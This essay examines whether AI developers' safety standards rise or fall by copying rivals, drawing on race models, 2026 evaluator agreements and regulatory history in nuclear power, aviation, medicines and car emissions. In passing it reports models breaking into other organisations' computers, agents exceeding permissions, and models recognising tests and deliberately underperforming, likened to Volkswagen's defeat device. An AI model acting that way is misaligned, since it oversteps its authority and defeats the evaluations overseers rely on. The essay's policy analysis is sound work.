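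A regulator would therefore want to know whether developers think a decisive prize is near. Political leaders have encouraged them to think so. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A developer that believes this has the incentives of a short race, whether or not it is true.

Han and colleagues also include developers that start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. In a short race, this strategy does no better than always being safe, because the rival reaches the prize before copying makes any difference. In a long race it can do much better, because an unsafe rival gets ahead for only one round. With no detection, these developers outcompete unsafe ones once p is above 0.25, while always-safe developers do so only once p is above 0.64.

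This is the best theoretical case for a conditional promise about safety, but it applies only to a long race in which developers copy a rival's safe behavior as well as its unsafe behavior. The developers in this race become safe again as soon as the rival does.

Both race models treat developers as equally influential. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the developers from Han's model in networks. Arranging them in a grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, hardly changed the results. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe conduct became much less common across most of the conditions tested. The simulations had at least 100 developers, so they are a poor guide to a market with only a few frontier developers. They suggest, though, that a regulator could influence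 a large industry by concentrating on its best-connected companies.

### How strongly developers match each other

Both papers start from developers that gain by cutting corners. An even simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how copying can carry a change up as well as down. Suppose two developers, A and B, set their strictness like this:

A's strictness = a + b × B's strictness
B's strictness = a + b × A's strictness

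Here a is what a developer would require regardless of its rival, and b is how strongly it matches the rival. Suppose both start at a strictness of 0.6, and A then lowers its own a by 0.05, perhaps to save money. B responds with a cut of b × 0.05, A responds to that with a further b² × 0.05, and so on. The cuts add up to

fall in A = 0.05 / (1 − b²)
fall in B = 0.05 × b / (1 − b²)

When matching is moderate (b = 0.5), the small saving lowers A by 0.067, to about 0.53, and B by 0.033, to about 0.57. When matching is strong (b = 0.9), the same saving lowers A by 0.263, to about 0.34, and B by 0.237, to about 0.36. If b reaches 1, every response is as large as the change that caused it, and the standards keep falling until they hit a limit.

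These equations work the same way for increases as for cuts. If A had raised its own requirement by 0.05, both standards would have risen by as much as they fell after the cut. Strong matching increases both the benefit of a good example and the harm of a bad one.

Developers may match cuts more readily than increases, because a company can relax a classifier in a day and save money immediately, while building one may take months. Suppose b is 0.9 for cuts and 0.5 for increases. A lowers its requirement by 0.05, waits for B to respond, and then raises it by 0.05. Once each has responded to the other, the cut lowers A's requirement by 0.263 and B's by 0.237, but the reversal raises them by only 0.067 and 0.033. Both developers end up about 0.20 below where they started, even though A reversed its original decision.

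OpenAI's competitor clause provides for matching a rival that cuts safeguards, but not one that adds them. In the example, b would therefore be zero for increases and could be close to 1 for cuts, unless the clause's condition on overall risk kept it lower.

Two careful developers with such a clause couldn't start lowering standards by themselves, because each could weaken its safeguards only after another company had released a dangerous model with weak ones. But a careless third developer could trigger both clauses at once. The two careful developers could then lower their safeguards to just above the third's level, as far as the condition on overall risk allowed.

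In its current policy, Anthropic promises to try to copy a rival's better safeguards and to keep up with its competitors if all of them are careful, so competition can push its standards up in some cases. Meta's "uniquely enable" test is closer to OpenAI's clause, since a rival's release can loosen it but a rival's restraint doesn't require Meta to add anything.

Nobody has measured b for AI developers, and measuring it would be hard. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, but each had just discovered that its own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Those discoveries could explain both pauses even if neither company was responding to the other, so the pauses are not clear evidence of strong matching. A better test is whether a company responds to a rival's safeguard when nothing has gone wrong at the company itself.

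### What spread after 2023

Anthropic has long argued that it can start a race to the top. In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic reviewed the results so far. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first one in September 2023. It also reported that some companies added classifiers to guard against biological weapons, similar to the classifiers Anthropic had built for ASL-3, and that California, New York and the EU began to require frameworks by law.

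Anthropic was less satisfied with its attempt to persuade other companies and governments of the risks, reporting only "some of this effect". Its evidence on biological weapons was still ambiguous after it supported a large laboratory trial, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

This assessment seems fair, though it probably gives Anthropic too much credit for the frameworks. Governments were asking for them at the Seoul summit, and a company that publishes one because the law requires it is not competing voluntarily. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before any of these laws existed, so the timing of those frameworks is better evidence of Anthropic's influence. But all three companies faced the same public concern about AI at the time.

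The quality of the frameworks suggests that companies did little to match their rivals' higher standards. In the December 2025 grading, two years after the first framework appeared, even the best framework scored well below what a company could have reached by copying its rivals' best practices. Companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a framework much more than they had adopted each other's best safeguards.

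Amodei argues that the race to the top often works through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. The recruitment mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete intensely for researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

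If Amodei is right about recruitment, competition for recruits should raise standards most for practices that candidates can see and admire from outside. A candidate can easily find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but would struggle to compare how well two companies protect their model weights.

### Who matched whom in autumn 2026

Autumn 2026 was a better test than the summer because Anthropic asked its rivals to follow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators with employee-like access, without waiting for others to do the same. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other parts of his plan, common standards and limits on the pace of progress, required coordination, and he noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

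Altman agreed with the call for pacing and pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply fully endorsed the plan, and Musk didn't outline any policy. His agreement with Amodei didn't commit xAI to anything an outsider could check. xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development.

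OpenAI followed up on 16 November by signing agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible partners but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which had called for similar steps across the industry, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. So it is unclear whether OpenAI was mainly matching Anthropic or satisfying the government.

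Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that publicly.

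OpenAI places considerable limits on its evaluators' access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and approves in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce can access. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find what they have missed.

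OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The new arrangement is still a large improvement on what came before. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within days and some of its practice within about two months. According to thezvi, Anthropic hasn't fully delivered employee-like access either. That leaves OpenAI with little competitive reason to go further, at least until Anthropic does. If two companies match each other's practice, they also copy each other's shortfalls, even while their promises stay the same.

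Google's behaviour is more like what the race models predict. It had not released a new flagship model since November 2025 and had never released the Gemini 3.5 Pro update it promised for June. According to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, wanted to release an early version of Gemini 4 "as soon as possible" and then "continue the fast-paced iterations." *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's strongest model yet on 28 October, a month after OpenAI shelved the model it had planned to release that month.

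His predecessor, Demis Hassabis, was among the supporters of Amodei's proposal, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Hassabis had stepped down in August, so his support was a poor guide to what Google would do.

The New Indian Express describes a newer race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players reach one of four outcomes, depending on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In the first, both pause, and in the second, both race. In the third, both would like to pause but each fears that the other won't. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the player behind uses the time to catch up. This outcome ends when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful than it had thought.

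Google's releases fit the fourth outcome but do not prove it, because Google was already late with Gemini 4 and would probably have released it quickly whatever OpenAI did. Fast releases are also compatible with strong safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the first Gemini 4 model, covers tests against the company's own framework, independent external testing, and the possibility that a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. There is no evidence that Google dropped a safeguard to catch up, or that it slowed down because its rivals had.

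The leaders also kept competing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Altman's pledge. Clubic's *Gemini 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded the same day by halving the prices of two of its GPT-6 models. This didn't contradict Amodei's proposal, which asked for slower progress in capability, not a halt to releases. It does show how differently companies treat competition over products and competition over safety, since OpenAI responded to a new product within hours but took up to two months to respond to a new safety practice.

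Governments gave companies little reason to slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A developer that delays a model can't count on either government to restrain its rivals. By the end of November, no other developer had publicly matched Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining.

Developers seem to match each other most readily on steps that the public can see and that barely slow them down, such as publishing a framework or giving evaluators access. They seem less ready to match a delay, because a delay matters most when rivals are close behind, which is also when those rivals gain the most from ignoring it.

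### Does a race to the top speed up the other race?

A company that wants rivals to copy its safeguards has to be a serious competitor, which in AI means building highly capable models. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore races on capability so that it can race on safety, and that its rivals respond by racing on both. He also considers the safety standard at the "top" of Anthropic's "race to the top" badly inadequate. If he is right, this competition speeds up AI progress and still leaves the industry without sufficient safeguards.

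Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He describes the aim as showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he believes its record supports the strategy overall.

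Whether making each generation of models safer justifies speeding up development depends on how speed affects risk. Suppose a leading company's example reduces the risk from each new generation by a third, but its presence also makes new generations arrive 50 percent faster. The risk per year is unchanged, because each generation carries two-thirds of the risk and generations arrive one and a half times as often. If what matters is the total risk over a fixed number of generations, that falls by about a third. But this assumes that safeguards don't need time, and Amodei himself argues for slowing down because they do.

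Armstrong's race model gives some support to both sides. When every team knows the others' capabilities, a team with a long lead can be more careful. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and if the team behind closes the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1. A careful company therefore has a reason to want a lead. But if its progress mainly spurs the others to catch up, the lead disappears and the company becomes less careful. Because American developers are so close in capability, Anthropic has probably gained little of the room for caution that a lead is supposed to provide.

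Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still lead on safety, though less powerfully. thezvi takes this as a reason not to race for first. The record doesn't show how much a company's position matters, because OpenAI copied the evaluator pledge when Anthropic was prominent and commercially successful, and nobody knows whether it would have copied a weaker rival.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it called for everyone to slow down. A limit that applied equally to all developers would tend to preserve the leader's position. This gives the companies behind a reason to distrust a standard that the leader proposes, even if the leader is sincere. The limit could still be a good idea, and Anthropic's own delay had the opposite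 effect, since it gave rivals time to catch up.

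## What happened to standards in other dangerous industries?

Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and cars have revised their safety rules for decades, long enough to see the results. Airlines became far safer while their rules kept tightening. American nuclear rules also tightened, and companies almost stopped building reactors. This difference depended partly on how strict the rules were, but also on when new rules took effect, who investigated failures, and whether anyone could check how a product behaved outside the test.

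### Nuclear power and the moving target

According to *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff, 1985), a large American reactor finished in the mid-1980s cost about six times as much, after inflation, as one finished in the early 1970s. Real costs rose by an average of 14 percent a year. Builders typically set aside 10 to 15 percent of the budget for surprises over the whole project, but used up about that much every year.

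Komanoff, an energy economist, blamed the high cost of building nuclear plants on new safety requirements that arrived during construction and on managers who failed to cope with them. His 1981 book, which Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) quotes at length, counts 21 official guides to acceptable reactor design in 1971 and 143 in 1978. When regulators learned of a new way a reactor could fail, they added a requirement and often applied it to half-built plants. Workers then had to tear out finished work, which disturbed neighbouring systems and held up other crews. Critics call this regulatory ratcheting.

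In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, temporarily stopped issuing licences, and official studies of the accident made more than a thousand recommendations, by the NRC's count. Reactors that were under construction at the time and later finished had a median cost, excluding interest, 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, takes this figure from a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, and considers changes during construction the best-documented cause of American cost growth.

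The timing of the new rules may have mattered more than their content. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that the changes after Three Mile Island added 10 percent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 percent to the cost of its materials. These increases are far smaller than the 2.8-fold rise in the cost of later plants. The comparison is imperfect because that rise also reflects rules from earlier in the 1970s and poor management. But it suggests that a builder who knew the rules in advance could have met them for much less.

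### How much did regulation cost?

Nobody has a good figure for how much of the rise in reactor costs came from regulation. Komanoff's comparison with coal plants helps because both industries faced the same inflation in wages and materials. New reactors cost 1.05 times as much as new coal plants in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978, even though the coal plants had added expensive pollution controls. Something specific to nuclear power was raising its cost, but the ratio doesn't show how much was due to strict rules and how much to bad management.

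Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied the construction costs of one standard reactor design. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules contributed to these costs, but the paper doesn't calculate how much.

It does attempt to break down the rise in direct costs for the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor. From 1976 to 2017, about 30 percent of that rise came from safety staff and inspectors interrupting construction. Roughly another 30 percent came from redesign for safety and other reasons, and most of the rest came from declining productivity that no rule had directly caused.

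People often apply this result too broadly. The Institute for Progress cites the paper as evidence that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the cost increase in a sample of plants. But the 30 percent figure applies to one building, whose direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's total. Regulation's share of the cost increase for the whole plant could be higher or lower.

*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, a critique by the Breakthrough Institute, describes nuclear regulation as tightening in two sudden jumps rather than gradually. The first followed the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* ruling, in which a federal appeals court required fuller environmental reviews. Licensing stopped for two years, and reactors finished under the new rules cost about 25 percent more. The second followed the accident at Three Mile Island, which exposed people living within 50 miles to an average radiation dose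 of about a sixth of a chest X-ray. The institute argues that the rules had come to target risks too small to observe.

Its account of the costs is more convincing than its case that the rules achieved little. Early regulators had overlooked earthquakes and tornadoes, so some tightening was necessary. The United States has had no reactor meltdown since 1979, but this doesn't show whether the later rules were responsible. By the rule of three, roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, so the record can't show whether a looser standard would have been safe enough.

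Power companies finished many half-built reactors during the 1980s, but plans for new ones collapsed. *Regulatory ratchet clicks, nukes are abandoned*, an article in a trade journal, counted 11 planned plants affected by the construction rules issued after the accident. Only five were still committed to construction, and all five were in jeopardy. Power companies burned coal and gas instead, and the nuclear rules did not account for the harm from those fuels. Komanoff told an anti-nuclear rally in 1979 that the industry was finished, but in *Nuclear Power* (2026) he supports new reactors, praises the safety record since 1979, and blames the cost of Georgia's recent Vogtle reactors on their owner's management.

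Other countries avoided the American pattern. South Korea built one standard design repeatedly, and its costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. The Institute for Progress notes, however, that nobody has independently audited these figures. France's costs rose only modestly within each series of similar reactors.

### "As low as reasonably achievable"

American radiation rules can tighten without any new evidence of harm. The NRC limits a worker's dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem. For about 50 years it has also required operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), and lower doses become achievable as equipment improves. Engineering codes have tightened in a similar way. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* observed in 1987 that once engineers learned that stronger construction was possible, it eventually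 became part of the codes.

ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that at low doses researchers struggle to tell cancers caused by radiation from those with other causes. If no dose is known to be safe, there is no obvious point at which to stop reducing exposure.

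An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA, and in July 2026 the commission proposed to abolish it. The new rule could take effect early in 2027. The commission kept the linear model, so it had not concluded that low doses were harmless. It argued that nobody could say how far below the limit was low enough. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a law that sets a speed limit and then requires drivers to go as slowly as they reasonably can. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that have protected people.

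Nieh has a point about the ambiguity, but he also attributed the reforms to "urgent demand" for electricity, partly from AI data centres. The commission therefore had a reason to loosen the standard that was unrelated to radiation. The Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Nieh as saying that exposure standards "are not changing." National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) also says that the limits stay the same, but Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) lists higher thresholds for public doses and for releases from plants among the changes.

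The same executive order may make it harder for the NRC to notice mistakes. In November the commission narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will no longer be able to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days, unless serious objections delay the change. The agency is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* quotes an NRC commissioner describing those who left as "the very senior, most experienced folks".

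### How aviation learned from other people's mistakes

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood their approach instructions and flew into a ridge outside Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

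The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a confidential safety reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes they would otherwise have an incentive to hide.

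A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can't write rules and has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator without judging its own work. The department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days, though it may reject them. American courts can't admit the board's reports as evidence in damages suits, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

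A 2024 study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The learning system doesn't explain all of this improvement of about 39-fold, because jet engines also became more reliable and simulators more realistic. But investigators often found the problems that better equipment then solved. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

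Airlines had reasons to cooperate despite fierce competition. A crash at one airline frightens passengers away from others, and the FAA's rules apply to all of them, so an airline that shares a lesson doesn't put itself at a disadvantage. International rules set minimum safety standards for airlines from different countries, though enforcement varies.

A reporting system helps only if somebody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The safety board then found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation, more than 15,000 times since October 2021. The data had been available for years, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

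### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition affected aircraft safety through the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient A320 in December 2010. The following July, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing dropped the idea of an all-new aircraft and within weeks launched the MAX, an updated 737.

The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's input. Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training. So Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual.

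The FAA's written standards did not get looser. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct one within seconds. That rating allowed the software to depend on a single sensor. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power to move the tail, but did not properly reassess the danger. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and a House of Representatives investigation concluded in 2020 that this had created conflicts of interest and weakened oversight.

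On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for similar reasons, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

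Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020. Congress tightened the rules on delegation the same month. These corrections came only after a second crash, although the FAA already had a warning from the first and an estimate of what would follow. Boeing's race to match Airbus had affected how it classified a hazard, and the FAA could have caught this only by checking the classification.

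### How a run of successes loosened the shuttle's standard

The space shuttle had no commercial rival for most of its missions, yet its safety standard also loosened. After a flight in 1981, engineers found erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets' joints. They studied it, concluded that there was enough safety margin, and kept flying. Later flights showed worse damage, which they also explained and accepted. Feynman later criticised them for accepting the erosion.

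The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that most of those involved followed NASA's procedures for assessing anomalies and did not knowingly break rules. Each safe return seemed to confirm their last assessment, and the damage they had accepted on one flight became the baseline for judging the next. The standard loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it or having to defend the change.

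On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the launch went ahead, killing all seven astronauts. Some of the engineers later said they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas NASA normally demanded proof that a launch was safe.

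Better use of the existing data might have changed the decision. Much of the discussion concerned the flights with damaged seals, and these had taken place in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also considered the flights without damage, all of which had taken place with seals at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. Damage had occurred on only 3 of the 20 flights in that range, but on all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

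One could object that Vaughan's account excuses individuals who ignored a direct warning. The commission gave more weight to poor communication and schedule pressure. Both explanations can be true, because schedule pressure makes people more willing to accept a reassuring analysis. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing another seven astronauts, investigators found that NASA had similarly come to treat strikes by falling foam as routine. Replacing the managers and redesigning the joint had not changed how NASA interpreted successful flights.

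### Medicines and the cost of proof

American drug law also tightened after disasters. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But a company could start selling a drug 60 days after submitting the evidence unless the agency objected.

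Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking its US distributor for more evidence. Congress responded to the scandal in 1962 by requiring the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug. It also required companies to prove through controlled studies that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety. Senator Estes Kefauver, who led the effort to pass the law, had already been campaigning against overpriced and useless medicines, and the scandal won him the votes he needed.

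In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the net cost to patients of a 1962 US law that required companies to prove new drugs were effective before selling them. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, he estimated that their net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

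Critics questioned both parts of Peltzman's calculation. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962, and the FDA argued that the number of important advances had held steady while minor variations disappeared. Peltzman also thought that doctors had soon stopped prescribing most drugs that didn't work. But the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved under the old law and found roughly 1,050 of them ineffective, so the market had not removed them.

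A comparison with Britain gives a better idea of the law's effect. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable requirement to prove effectiveness. If scientific difficulties common to both countries caused the threefold fall, American regulation could explain the further halving in the United States. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the full sixfold fall. British regulators also became stricter after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the total effect of regulation.

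Peltzman's argument gained political force when AIDS patients began protesting against the wait for new drugs. People who die for lack of a good drug are usually hard to identify, unlike those harmed by a bad one, but AIDS made them visible. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on an early indicator, such as a blood test, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

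The FDA's accelerated approval program deliberately loosened the evidence standard and included a way to correct mistakes, though correction can be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then, Congress had given the agency the power to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval, and a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail them.

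### Cars that recognised the test

California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did, because of the smog in Los Angeles. Federal law lets the state apply for permission to set stricter standards than the rest of the country, and since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards. Congress brought national standards closer to California's in 1990, and California then tightened its own again.

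The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). A carmaker that wants to sell in a large market with strict emissions rules has to build cleaner cars. Making separate versions for other markets can be expensive, and a company that has already paid for cleaner technology gains if its rivals have to use it too. Vogel writes that German carmakers, which already met American standards for their exports, were more willing than their French and Italian competitors to accept strict European rules in the 1980s.

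In race models, developers copy whatever is profitable, and here a government had made the stricter product profitable. The effect depends on access to a market that companies can't afford to leave, and on the right to set stricter rules there. That right is not secure. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions revoking several of California's permissions, including the one for its planned phase-out of new petrol cars, and California sued.

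Stricter limits also increased the incentive to cheat. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide with software that detected an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where some vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

The researchers who exposed this had expected the cars to pass. The International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to show Europe that diesels could be clean under American rules, so it commissioned West Virginia University to test cars on the road with portable equipment. The team reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened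 not to approve its next models.

Regulators had known for years that a fixed test encourages manufacturers to design for the test. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines had settled American claims that their engines passed the laboratory test but polluted more on the motorway. From 2017 the European Union added tests on the road, though it initially let new diesel models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in them. The change loosened the standard on paper but tightened it in practice, because many diesels had been emitting several times the limit in normal driving.

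### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The cases differ in who could discover a failure and what happened to the rules afterwards.

| Case | What triggered revision | Who investigated | Could rules loosen? | One floor for all rivals? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | New failure modes, a court ruling, Three Mile Island | The regulator and outside commissions | Rarely until the order of 2025 | Yes for reactors, but not for coal | No later meltdown, but very few new projects |
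| Airlines | Crashes and reported near misses | An independent board | Yes, through normal rule-making | Largely | Deaths per boarding down about 39 times |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes | Foreign investigators, Congress and others | Yes in practice, through delegation | Same written rules for every American maker | 346 deaths, then stricter certification |
| Space shuttle | Seal damage that engineers came to accept | Mostly NASA and its contractor until the accident | Yes, without a formal decision | No direct rival | Seven deaths, and a similar failure in 2003 |
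| Medicines | Poisonings, thalidomide, then AIDS | The regulator, Congress and researchers | Yes, with later trials as a check | Yes, within the United States | Better evidence, fewer new drugs |
| Car emissions | Smog, then tests on real roads | California and outside researchers | Yes, through federal politics | No, since states could choose California's rules | Strict rules spread, and some makers cheated |

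AI changes much faster than any of these products. Twenty-four years separated the two main American drug laws, and a certified aircraft design stays in service for decades, so an investigation that takes a year still produces useful lessons. A frontier AI model may have several successors within that year. To avoid being outdated by the time they took effect, the rules would have to cover what stays the same from one model to the next, such as how developers isolate models during tests.

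Aviation also has far more comparable events to learn from than AI does. Airlines carry roughly five billion passengers a year on a few types of aircraft, and a drug trial can likewise include thousands of patients. AI developers release far fewer frontier models, each different from the last. They do have plenty of data on common failures, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, so a reporting system like aviation's could work well for those. For catastrophes, AI is closer to nuclear power, where a single accident can change the rules for decades and a clean record is only weak evidence of safety.

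Most of the harm in these cases could also be contained once somebody acted. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX or withdraw a drug, which protected everyone who had not already been hurt. An AI developer can withdraw a model with the same effect only until somebody else has a copy of its weights.

Late safety changes should cost AI developers much less than they cost reactor builders, unless they require a company to repeat a long training run. A new requirement for a half-built reactor may mean breaking up concrete, while a developer can often add monitoring or a classifier to an existing model within weeks. But this flexibility also weakens the California effect, because a company can turn on a safeguard only in the markets that require it.

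Investigators could find Volkswagen's defeat device in the software and prosecutors could ask who had ordered it, but an AI model that has learned to recognise tests may contain no such code, and there may be no one who ordered the behaviour.

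## What would keep threshold-setting tied to evidence instead of to rivals?

Airlines can share safety lessons with little disadvantage because the same rules bind their competitors. Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by testing its cars on real roads. AI developers have no common rules about dangerous capabilities, and they produce most of the evidence about their own models. Proposals from 2026 call for measuring every developer's models in the same way, letting outsiders check the results, and slowing the leading companies down together. Standards would also need some protection against revisions made for convenience.

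### A common floor

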